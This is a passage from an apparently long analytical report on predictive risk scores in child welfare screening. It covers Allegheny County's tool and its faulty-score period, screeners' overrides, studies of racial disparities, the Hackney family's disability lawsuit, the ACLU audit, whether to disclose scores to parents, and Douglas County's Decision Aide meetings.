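The change in who was investigated had lasted. Staff became 2 percentage points more likely overall to investigate a GPS report, with large increases for children under the high-risk rule and decreases for all others. The gain in case openings had disappeared. Investigated GPS cases were 8 percentage points, or 20 percent, less likely to lead to services than before the county had the tool, even though the investigated children now had higher scores. The likelihood also fell by 18.4 percent for CPS cases, so much of the decline probably came from other changes in the agency.

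Removals within 180 days of a GPS investigation fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 33.4 percent, and removals after CPS investigations fell by 33.3 percent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that other policy changes may explain at least part of the drop. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services is less cautious in its September 2023 summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. It attributes the fall in case openings to other policies because CPS cases show a similar fall, but presents the fall in removals as "reflecting improvements in screening decisions", although removals fell by almost the same proportion in CPS cases. The department notes that the CPS change in removals was not statistically significant, which leaves room for some effect of the tool. Even so, it uses the CPS comparison to explain away the unfavourable result on case openings and largely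 disregards it when crediting better screening for the fall in removals.

The best evidence for the tool comes from the cases that screeners closed. The likelihood that one of these children would return within 180 days in a new report that led to services fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 41 percent, which suggests that the children screeners set aside were less often in need. For investigated children, the same likelihood rose by 2.8 percentage points. The evaluators read this as a sign that the tool was directing investigators to the right families, but it could equally mean that the first investigation had not solved the problem. They also write that, if investigation and services were effective, one might expect fewer of these returns. Neither evaluation measured whether the services helped.

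Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince call the overall improvement modest and argue that the combined effect of tool and policy may matter most, since an agency is unlikely to introduce one without the other. That is reasonable for a county considering adopting both, but less helpful to one that wants to know whether it could get the same results by changing its rules without using the score. To find out, Allegheny would have had to hide the score for a random half of GPS reports while keeping every other rule the same. It decided against a randomised trial, mainly for what it called practical reasons.

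## Allegheny County: how call screeners use and override the score

During the first 17 months of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, from August 2016 to December 2017, a software fault meant that call screeners often saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. The county discovered the fault only later. Researchers could not ethically show hotline staff wrong scores on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see whether staff would follow such scores, and a partial substitute for the trial the county never ran. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) concluded that staff often decided against a score when it was wrong.

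### When the monitor showed the wrong score

The fault was in the live database queries that supplied the model's data. Some queries returned zero instead of a count of past events or a "yes", so a family with a long record could appear to have a short one. Other mismatches had ordinary causes, such as staff later naming a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. Screeners could still find the correct information in the underlying files.

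The researchers recalculated the score each family should have had and compared this corrected score with the displayed one. If screeners relied only on the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would have the same chance of an investigation, whatever their corrected scores.

The tool's launch changed which families staff chose to investigate. They sent about 45 percent of referrals for investigation both before and after it, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for. By default, referrals with a corrected foster care score of 18 or more are investigated unless a supervisor agrees to close the case. The share of these referrals that staff sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 percent after the launch, while the share fell for referrals with low and moderate scores.

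Staff did not follow the displayed score blindly, however. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators, who never saw the scores, largely confirmed these choices, opening cases for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

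Staff also seemed to resist false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of the referrals shown with a mandatory screen-in flag, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, although they needed a supervisor's approval to close any flagged case.

In 2022, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data with a stricter method in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Only some of their earlier favourable findings held up. They could partly predict the error in a family's displayed score from its records, so the fault had not occurred at random. A family with a long history probably had more entries for the fault to turn into zeros. Staff may therefore have treated underestimated families differently because those families were in more trouble, rather than because anyone had noticed a wrong score.

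To deal with this, they compared referrals with the same corrected score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. Among the families whom staff investigated, the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were nearly three times as high for those whose score was too low. These families were worse off, and the results are good evidence that screeners can recognise danger that the score underestimates.

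The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The 2022 paper reports only 41 referrals on which the flag appeared by mistake. If the earlier analysis had about as many, the gap between 66 and 57 percent amounts to roughly four families. In the stricter comparison, staff were more likely to investigate wrongly flagged families than similar families without the flag, and investigators were less likely to find that these families needed services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but they interpret the results as a slight tendency towards automation bias. Such a tendency would not be surprising, because a screener has to persuade a supervisor to close a flagged case but does not have to persuade anybody to go along with the flag.

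The fault also raises doubts about how much the flag itself achieved. According to the 2022 paper, 2,849 referrals after the launch should have carried the flag, but only 891 displayed it. Staff investigated these families at about the same rate whether or not they saw the flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the displayed scores were usually still high enough to serve as a warning, or that the launch made staff pay more attention to family histories in general. The county's own evaluation summary shows that several other rules changed at the launch, although the 2020 paper attributes the rise in investigations to the tool because no other policy appeared to have changed at the time.

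De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped staff. They could check the files themselves and had learned to read them before the score existed. The tool also gave them a number with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might equally have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the files. It may also have helped that screeners make their own recommendation before they run the tool.

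### The tool alone and the tool with a screener

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the first version of the tool decide alone. The county has never done this and says it does not intend to, but critics fear that budget cuts could one day push an agency into it. Using the corrected scores for referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 on which staff had a choice, the researchers assumed that the county investigated every referral scoring 15 or more and closed the rest. They chose 15 because the screen labelled such scores "high risk" and because this rule would have led to about as many investigations as staff actually ordered.

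Under the simulated rule, the county would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who had the score but made their own decisions investigated 61.8 and 52.8 percent, a gap of 9 points. They investigated about 2,400 fewer Black children and about 400 more white children than the rule would have, counting a child again each time someone reported the family. The cut-off of 15 produces one of the largest gaps of any cut-off from 10 upwards, but the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at all of them.

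Fogliato and colleagues ran a similar exercise with the scores that staff actually saw. They found that following the tool alone would have meant investigating 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of other referrals, while staff investigated 62 and 53 percent. Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating 65 percent of families from poor neighbourhoods and 54 percent of other families, whereas staff investigated the two groups at almost the same rate.

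A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If children in one group face more danger, perhaps because more of them live in poverty, an agency that investigates both groups at the same rate will miss some of the children in danger. Cheng and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gap that staff removed was unjustified.

The simulated rule was also more accurate by the researchers' measure, at 51.0 percent against 46.5 percent for staff. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months, and a closed case as correct if neither happened. These are close to the events that the first version was built to predict, so the comparison favours the tool. It also suffers from decision dependency, because closing a case itself made the child less likely to enter foster care. When the researchers watched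 screeners work, the screeners were asking whether there was food in the fridge, whether someone had left the child alone and whether the parents were using drugs, rather than trying to predict foster care.

### How screeners correct the score

In July 2021 the same team observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. By then the county had moved to later versions of the tool, so the interviews are only indirect evidence of why staff decided as they did in 2016 to 2018.

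One screener reviewed a report about a single mother of four whom a friend had accused of using drugs and neglecting the children. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because some of the children were young, one had recently missed school and several had serious dental problems. The screener said that any one or two of these facts would not have been enough. Another screener correctly guessed that a family would score very high because it had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in investigating the parents.

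Six screeners and three supervisors said that the tool scored families with long government records too high and families without them too low. Black families in the county have more such records on average, so a screener who discounts the score for this reason will narrow the racial gap even without considering race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome", and most of those who discussed the matter said that they did not base their decisions on race.

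Five screeners did consider race, by allowing for bias in who gets reported. One described a 15-year-old white boy who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had tried for five years to get the family to come in but had never reported them, and the screener believed this was because the boy was white. Another imagined a caller who is shocked to hear Black parents swear at their children, although nobody is hurting the children.

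Screeners also had information that the model lacked or weighed badly. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a first-person account on the research group's blog, describes a report about a couple with a one-year-old. The caller alleged cocaine use and a filthy house, and the couple's records showed past drug problems. When the agency sent someone to check, the house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and the father had a job, though he said he was using drugs again. A score alone could not settle a case like this, and staff often discussed such cases with colleagues in nearby cubicles.

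These corrections depend on what screeners believe about the model, and some of those beliefs were out of date. One screener told the researchers that the tool ignored the allegation, however extreme. Another said that families on welfare scored higher than similar families with private insurance. The second version of the model had changed both of these things more than two years earlier, although a supervisor pointed out that poorer families may still score higher because of other records. Kawakami, one of the interviewers, and the same nine colleagues published a separate paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), on workers' practices and the support they want from algorithms.

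Screeners cannot easily find out whether their corrections to the score are right. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, they do not normally learn the outcome of a referral, whether they closed it or sent it on, except in the rare case of a child's death or near-death. A screener may therefore hear about a closed case that ended this way but never about needless investigations.

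The hierarchy adds to the pressure on screeners, because supervisors see the score and make the final decision. One screener told Cheng and colleagues, "I have very limited power". A supervisor, by contrast, said that under the computer's rule they would have to assign a family with a score of 16 for investigation, "and we're not doing that". The county's rules never required an investigation at that score, so the remark suggests that at least one person with the authority to override the tool felt more pressure from the score than the written policy imposed.

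### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

Cheng and colleagues' simulation seems at first to conflict with the county's own account of the research. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* states that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". It reports that, among the highest-risk referrals, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families fell by 83 percent, from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

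That estimate comes from work by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, whose figures changed considerably between versions. Their September 2022 draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, reported a 98 percent reduction for scores of 19 and 20, and no significant effect across all referrals. The final version, published in a journal in July 2026, reports a reduction of 6.0 points for scores of 18 to 20, from about 9.2 to about 3.2. This 65 percent reduction is substantial but clearly smaller than the one in the county's summary.

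The final paper covers 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. These are the less serious referrals, which staff can choose whether to investigate. The paper uses a later version of the model to score the older referrals, so that families before and after the launch can be compared. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child. The launch cut this gap by 3.3 points. Among families with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points and fell by 3.1. The yearly figures show that the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, while the reduction among families with the highest scores lasted.

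Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the Black-white gap in removals within three months of a referral narrowed by 1.7 to 1.9 points, or about half. The share of referrals that staff closed but that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black families and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white families. The larger proportional drop for white families suggests that the tool led staff to investigate some high-risk white families they would not have investigated before.

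These findings and the simulation can both be right because they rest on different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Cheng and colleagues mainly compare the decisions of staff who have the tool with those the tool would make on its own. The table shows the percentage-point gap in investigation rates between Black and other children in the three studies. The studies define the groups and select the referrals somewhat differently, so the figures are best compared within each row.

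| | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (2015 to May 2018) | 11.3 | 9 | 20 |
| Fogliato and colleagues (2015 to 2017) | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues (2010 to September 2019) | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

The studies agree that staff with the tool did not treat the groups more unequally than staff did before, but differ on whether the gap narrowed.

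A tool that narrows the gap between Black and white children when staff use it could widen that gap if it made the decisions alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 Black and 100 white children are reported. Fifty of the Black children and 30 of the white children have high scores, partly because the Black children's families have longer records.

| Children investigated | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
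|---|---|---|---|
| Black, high score (50) | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| White, high score (30) | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Black, low score (50) | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| White, low score (70) | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| All Black children (100) | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| All white children (100) | 39 | 45 | 30 |
| Gap | 16 | 10 | 20 |

Before the tool, staff investigate 70 percent of high-scoring Black children but only 60 percent of high-scoring white children. With the tool, they investigate Black and white children with the same score at the same rate, and the overall gap in investigation rates falls from 16 to 10 percentage points. If the tool alone decided, children with the same score would also be treated equally, but the gap would be 20 points, because no low-scoring children would be investigated and a larger share of Black children have high scores. Whether equal treatment by score is fair depends on whether the scores reflect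 danger equally well in both groups. Comparing children with equal scores cannot settle this, because the comparison assumes that they do.

Rittenhouse and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the default rule for high scores, which they say limits the role of human bias. But for 17 of the 38 months they studied after the launch, the faulty monitor failed to show the flag on about two-thirds of the referrals that should have carried it. They describe the fault as affecting a small fraction of referrals, whereas by Fogliato and colleagues' count the displayed score exactly matched the corrected one in only 22 percent of them, although most of the errors were small. Rittenhouse and colleagues used recalculated scores, which protects their estimate of the gap from the fault but does not show that the flag caused the improvement, since most flags were missing during those 17 months.

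They also assume that no other change at the time of the launch affected Black and white families differently, and they know of no such change in how the county screened reports. The relaxed home visit rule probably did affect them differently, but it would have widened the gap, so it cannot explain why the gap narrowed.

Two of the study's three authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, have a stake in the result. They built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. They disclose all this, and the study's methods can be criticized like any other study's. Chouldechova, who co-wrote both papers on the faulty scores, had earlier published an audit of the model with Vaithianathan. The Pulitzer Center emphasized this link when it reported the finding that the tool alone would recommend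 investigating two-thirds of Black children. Cheng and colleagues did not build the tool and had funding from the National Science Foundation, but they relied on the county for data and access, as every study of the hotline must. The county deserves some credit for opening its records to researchers who then published findings that were awkward for it.

### Who trains, protects and credits the screeners

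If a risk score is fairer when staff use it than on its own, part of that fairness comes from the work staff do on every shift. An agency that relies on this work has obligations to them.

The screeners who were not misled by the faulty scores had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, and no study has tested this. If hotline screeners stay about as long as the average caseworker nationally, which is under two years, few of the original staff are still there. The county could help newer staff with little extra work. A screener already makes a recommendation before she runs the tool, so the county could later tell her what happened to those families, including the ones she recommended not investigating. It could also tell staff what each new version of the model includes, so that they don't correct for faults that have been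 fixed.

Screeners who override the score are hard to protect, because disagreeing with the tool is riskier for them than agreeing with it. If they close a flagged case and the child later comes to harm, their reason for closing it is on file. The screeners who correct the score most conscientiously therefore take the most personal risk. An agency could reduce this imbalance by also reviewing a sample of cases in which staff followed the flag and the family turned out to be fine.

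Screeners may also get the least credit for narrowing the racial gap. By the accuracy measure that Cheng and colleagues used, staff did worse than the tool, and some of the decisions that narrowed the gap presumably count as errors. In its summary, the county credits the improvement to the tool. Managers who think the tool made decisions fairer have less reason to pay for experienced screeners. The county's own ethics reviewers made it a condition that the tool not be used as an excuse to cut staff.

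Five of the nine screeners said they allowed for racial bias in reporting, so whether a Black family benefits from that correction may depend on who takes the call. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less from screener to screener after the tool's launch, which helps families who might otherwise have had an unusually harsh screener. But an agency that wants all screeners to allow for biased reports should say so in its training and policy.

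In October 2019, just after the period covered by these studies' screening data, the county extended its rule of closing low-scoring referrals by default to families with children as young as seven. When the tool produced faulty scores, screeners were best at spotting families whose scores were too low. If staff think a family covered by the wider rule has been scored too low, they now have to override the software to keep the referral from being closed.

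## Allegheny County: what parents and outside reviewers object to

Allegheny County does not tell parents or their lawyers the score, so parents cannot challenge it the way a screener can, by opening the family's file and arguing with her supervisor. The best-known complaint about the tool comes from a couple who still do not know whether it affected what happened to them.

### The Hackney family

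In the autumn of 2021 Andrew and Lauren Hackney's seven-month-old daughter began refusing her bottle. Formula was scarce across the country, so the couple had driven from Pennsylvania to West Virginia to find some, and they had to change brands. On their paediatrician's advice they took her to hospital, where doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition. Andrew has borderline intellectual functioning and the after-effects of a stroke, and Lauren has a mild intellectual disability, anxiety and an attention disorder. In November, as the baby was recovering, the county took her into foster care. The parents came to suspect that the screening tool had singled them out because of their disabilities, as Ho and Burke reported in *Not magic*, a 2023 investigation for the Associated Press (AP).

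Most of the details that have come out since concern what people said and did. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) draws on the couple's legal complaint. A caller told the state hotline that both parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand that the baby needed more frequent feeding. A nurse allegedly told the caseworker she thought the baby should not go back to her parents, because "they all seem to have disabilities". The caseworker noted two or three feeds a day, but Andrew says he had answered only for himself and that four adults shared the feeding, six to nine times a day. A supervisor then applied for emergency custody, in an application that mentioned the parents' apparent disabilities. All of this is the family's selection from the record, and the county does not comment on litigation.

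Much less is known about the tool's role in the case. County officials say that running it is standard for neglect allegations, so it probably produced a score for the Hackneys, but the county will not disclose one. A high score would have made an investigation the default, but a report about a malnourished baby in hospital might well have led to one anyway. The only direct evidence that the tool played a part comes from the family's lawyer, Robin Frank, in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* Repeating what her clients had told her, Frank says that when they asked how to get their daughter back, their caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If the caseworker did say this, either she was guessing or someone had broken the county's rule that caseworkers never learn the score.

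### The federal inquiry and the lawsuit

In October 2022 Frank filed a complaint with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. She also filed or helped with complaints for two other Allegheny families, which involved mental health conditions and recovery from addiction. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids state and local governments to discriminate on the basis of disability. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* reports that two people told AP that the division's lawyers had cited AP's earlier reporting on the tool when urging them to complain. Frank says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

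It is unclear what became of the inquiry. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that opposes the tool, wrote on its blog in April 2026 that it had "no idea" whether the investigation was continuing and doubted that it was (NCCPR, 2026). This is a critic's guess and is not evidence of what the investigators found.

The Hackneys sued in county court in February 2024, alleging disability discrimination, conspiracy and due process violations. They sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*. Neither WPXI's report nor Ward's mentions the screening tool. By then a family court judge had allowed the county to seek a permanent place for the girl with her foster parents. WPXI reported that the foster parents had already adopted her, while Ward reported that a hearing on permanent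 custody was two months away.

In 2026 a federal judge declined to dismiss the lawsuit, according to NCCPR, which cites a local television report. At this stage a judge normally decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would break the law, so the ruling does not show that the county or a model discriminated. NCCPR predicts that the algorithm "also will be on trial". It may come up, but nobody is suing its developers, and the policy that the family's lawyer alleges, of ending the parental rights of intellectually disabled people, could exist in a county with no model. If the family's lawyers obtain the hotline record, it should show what the screener saw and what she did about it.

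### What the ACLU audit tested

The Hackneys cannot show how the tool treated them, but outside researchers have examined how it treats families with similar records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit organisation of statisticians, obtained the model's weights from the county, along with records of referrals from 2010 to 2014. Their audit, the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, mainly concerns the version in use in July 2021, four months before the county took the Hackneys' baby. The title of HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) makes a stronger claim than the audit, in which the researchers say they are not judging whether the tool is "fair". They changed one design choice at a time and measured the effect on accuracy and racial gaps.

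The choice that mattered most was giving a whole family a single result. In the audit's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. The 15-year-old's score brings the whole family under the high-risk rule, and the screener does not see that the five-year-old scored 5.

When the auditors gave each child a separate score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each number, except at the two ends of the scale. Under the county's household rule, 33 percent of Black households would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20 percent of other households. Family size does not explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children. These figures show what the tool would have recommended for past referrals. Staff who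 used it narrowed the gap by departing from its recommendations. The developers had reported the tool's accuracy for individual children. When the auditors measured accuracy for households, which is how screeners use the tool, accuracy was sometimes lower and false alarms more common.

The household rule has some justification. Under a policy older than the tool, county staff must assess every child on a referral, and a teenager in danger is a good reason to visit even if the call was about a toddler. But the label does not show which child prompted it, so the screener cannot use it to decide what an investigator should look for.

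The auditors also retrained the model without certain groups of predictors, including the "ever-in" predictors, which record whether someone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits.

| Records left out | AUC (0.739 with all records) | What the audit found about these records |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 0.737 | 27 percent of Black households had such a record, compared with 9 percent of others; leaving the records out cut the share of affected families labelled high-risk by more than 10 percent |
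| Behavioural health | Within 0.01 | Otherwise identical people scored 0 to 3 points higher if the alleged perpetrator had such a record |
| All "ever-in" predictors | 0.737 | In referrals listing five or more people, the racial gap in recommended investigations fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points |

The model ranks children almost equally well without these records, so the ethics reviewers' argument for using the most accurate tool gives little reason to include them. Whether to use them is therefore a policy choice that the county could make on other grounds, such as whether a jail booking that never led to a conviction should still count against a parent twenty years later. In Los Angeles County, the same developers left out criminal history and postcodes because of community concerns about racial bias.

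Judging by the same figures, removing predictors would probably achieve little by itself. Accuracy barely falls and about nine-tenths of the racial gap in large households remains, because the other records contain nearly the same information. AUC averages over the whole scale, whereas the default rule depends only on the highest scores, so the model may not flag the same endangered children even if AUC barely changes.

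The audit describes the cut-offs of 18 and 12 that trigger the default rules but does not test others, so it cannot show how much of the gap is due to the county's choice of cut-offs. It also quotes a footnote in which the developers called a different threshold, used to choose predictors, "rather arbitrary". When AP asked about this, the developers replied that the footnote referred to their exploration of over 800 variables more than five years earlier.

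The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023, before they published, but it did not respond to either request. Eight days after the first request, AP reported a statement in which the county said it was not aware of any concerns about the disability-related variables from past evaluations or community feedback. In March, the county's spokesman did not answer AP's detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms.

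### What "high risk" means to a parent

The county defends the use of disability data in general, saying that the data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told the ABA Journal that she knows of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computer, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, objects that such data describe what parents are rather than what they do. She told AP that disabled parents are overrepresented in the child welfare system although there is no evidence that they harm their children more often.

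The county and LaLiberte could both be right, because the model predicts whether a child will be removed. Suppose that 100 disabled parents and 100 other parents come to an agency's attention, and that five children in each group are in real danger. The agency removes ten children from the disabled parents and five from the others, because its caseworkers find disabled parents harder to trust. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that a disabled parent is twice as likely to lose a child, although the danger is the same in both groups. The worry is plausible, since a federal report in 2012 noted that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody in as many as 80 percent of cases.

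The county's officials have been fairly open about what the model predicts. Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of the department, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that the department's real worry was serious abuse and neglect, but that the developers had modelled new reports and removal. According to a caption in WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*, the county describes the tool as predicting foster care placement within two years. The distinction between these outcomes and harm tends to disappear in everyday use. AP's article on the Hackneys opens by describing a tool that predicts which children could be "at risk of harm", and the label on the screener's monitor reads "high-risk" without specifying the risk.

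A parent who wants to contest the "high-risk" label needs to know whether it means that her child is in danger or that the agency has often removed children from families with records like hers. She can answer the first claim with a paediatrician's letter, a full fridge and a relative who helps at night, but that evidence does not rebut the second. For that, she would have to argue that those removals were often unjustified or that her records are wrong, and she cannot do either without knowing which records the model used. The label does not mean that removal is likely, since the agency removes fewer than half of the children even at the top of the scale.

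### The case for and against telling parents

The ACLU asks whether families can learn that a score exists, understand what produced it, and challenge both the score and the data behind it. Frank told AP, in a story also published by the Pulitzer Center, that many people do not know Allegheny County uses the tool, and that families should have everything in their file. The ACLU's Anjana Samant told the ABA Journal that she knew of no agency that tells parents or their lawyers the score. Thad Paul, a manager in a county child welfare agency, said in an AP story carried by Medical Xpress (2022) that withholding the score from families was "unethical", because "it's their life and their history".

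The most practical reason to tell parents is that they can spot mistakes. Charity Chandler-Cole, who sits on a Los Angeles County commission for children, was arrested as a teenager for shoplifting underwear for her younger sister, and a court later expunged the offence. Years later someone reported that a grand piano had been thrown at her nephew in her home. She did not own a piano, and social workers quickly cleared her. She fears that a model would count both events against her without accounting for how they ended. An agency is unlikely to notice such errors on its own, given that Allegheny's tool displayed wrong scores for 17 months.

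Showing parents their scores also carries serious risks. The county's restrictions are meant to keep the score out of later decisions, but a score in the parents' file could soon reach the judge, the foster parents and the lawyer for the other side. Parents could also misread it. A parent who learns that her family scored 20 may take it as a judgment of her, when it may reflect one teenager's records. Parents who discover that mental health treatment can raise a score might avoid treatment, but the county has already published the list of variables, so keeping individual scores secret does not reduce that risk.

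Most of these objections apply more to the score itself than to the reasons behind it. Once a county has decided to investigate, it could tell parents that it used a statistical tool, what outcome the tool predicts, and which of their records raised the score. It could let them correct those records and have the family scored again, and it could bar anyone except the parents from mentioning the score in court. To do this, an agency would have to understand its own tool, and some do not. The head of Los Angeles County's agency told AP that the workings of its model were "beyond our expertise", and a spokeswoman for Larimer County, Colorado, said it did not have the variables or weights. Allegheny does not have this excuse, since it gave the ACLU the weights.

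An explanation still wouldn't give every parent a way to change the result. A mother who once spent a night in jail can learn that this raised her score, but if the record is accurate, she has nothing to correct. Appealing the score is a weak remedy once an investigator has come to her home. Leaving out "ever-in" predictors, such as whether she has ever been in jail, would help her more than any notice.

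### Whether the score stays at the hotline

Putnam-Hornstein describes the score as advisory and as one part of a larger review. Hiding the score from caseworkers is not enough to confine its influence to the hotline. A caseworker who receives a mild complaint about a family with a long record can guess why the hotline sent it on. If she knows how the default rule works, she can infer something about the score from the referral.

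No study has tested whether this affects what Allegheny's caseworkers decide. An experiment with more than 400 caseworkers in Poland, which NCCPR summarises, suggests that it could. All of them read the same facts about a family, written either as a professional's report or in the voice of a family member. Those who read the professional version judged the family more harshly. The experiment did not involve risk scores, but a high-risk label is also an official description that a caseworker may absorb before she meets the parents. The Hackneys' caseworker had already read a referral in which a person, rather than the tool, introduced the parents by their disabilities.

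## Douglas County, Colorado: what caseworkers said when they saw the score

In Douglas County, Colorado, researchers could study meetings in which staff discussed real families with the score on the screen, whereas in Allegheny they had to use case records and interviews to infer how staff treated the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the Douglas County meetings in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the score rarely changed anyone's mind.

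### Team meetings and the Decision Aide

Douglas County is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver. It had 346,000 residents in 2018, and its poverty rate of 3.7 percent was the lowest in Colorado. State rules require a group of staff, called the RED team (for "Read, Evaluate, Direct"), to discuss most referrals, so most decisions do not rest with a single call screener.

*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the county screened referrals before it had a risk score. Two or three teams met each morning to review the previous day's referrals. Each team had at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and its members changed daily. They looked up the family's court records and earlier contact with the agency, discussed a set of questions about risk and safety, and tried to agree on whether to investigate. The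 supervisor approved the decision, and a second supervisor reviewed any decision to close a case involving a child under six. About 15 percent of referrals skipped the meeting because they were urgent, did not meet the conditions for an assessment or concerned teenagers in crisis.

In 2017 the county hired the group at Auckland University of Technology that had built Allegheny's tool. The group first calculated scores for old referrals to see how staff had decided on them. Staff had investigated 46 percent of the children with the lowest score, although only 0.3 percent of those children entered care within two years. They had also closed the referrals of more than 40 percent of the children with the highest score, and 27 percent of those children were reported again and entered care within two years.

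The county wanted a tool because of these gaps, but not all of them are mistakes. The law requires staff to consider whether the present allegation amounts to abuse or neglect, while the score estimates the chance of removal mostly from the family's history. A team can therefore be right to investigate a bruise on a child with no history, or to close a trivial complaint about a family with a long one.

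Douglas County introduced its Decision Aide in February 2019 in a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' project web page, *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The county was still using a decision aid in 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The model drew on 460 items, mostly child protection and public benefits records, and left out race and parents' criminal records. Staff saw a dial with a score from 1 to 20 beside a chart of the removal rate at each score. The predicted chance of removal within two years was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20.

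The county had to decide when the teams should see the score. Showing it at the start would save time and might keep a team from settling on a view and then interpreting the score to fit it. But staff feared that a team that saw a high score first would order an investigation without further thought. After trying both orders over four weeks, the county chose to show the score at the end. A team discusses the referral as it always has and reaches an initial decision before opening the score and taking it into account. Investigators do not see the score, and the county tried not to assign an investigation to a caseworker who had sat on the team.

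Showing the score only after the group has agreed keeps it from influencing the discussion. However, to act on the score, someone then has to reopen a question the group considers settled.

Everyone on the teams had three hours of training. Trainers explained that the score summarised a family's history, did not reflect the current allegation and did not dictate any decision. They also ran mock meetings with past cases. Even so, the recordings suggest that staff knew little about the tool. Some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used. One said only that a high score meant "a lot of risk factors".

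Staff needed to know more than that to interpret the score properly. When the developers checked it against later deaths and near-deaths in the Denver area, children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other referred children to have such an incident. Among Black children, the figure was only 1.4 times, though the numbers were too small to show whether the difference was real. The developers advised that screeners should know about this possible difference. Caseworkers who don't know which records the model uses are unlikely to know for which children it may work less well.

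### How the teams talked about the score

The county filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. They covered 207 referrals, and teams could see the score for some of these. Research assistants transcribed the discussions and coded by hand how long each stage took. The researchers then sorted caseworkers' remarks into themes.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral, with a range of one to 40 minutes. Most referrals were ambiguous. For example, the caller had left out key details, divorcing parents were accusing each other, or the family had a long record with no clear bearing on the new complaint.

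When the score agreed with the team's decision, caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. They said a score "makes sense" or "sounds about right", and one said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team.

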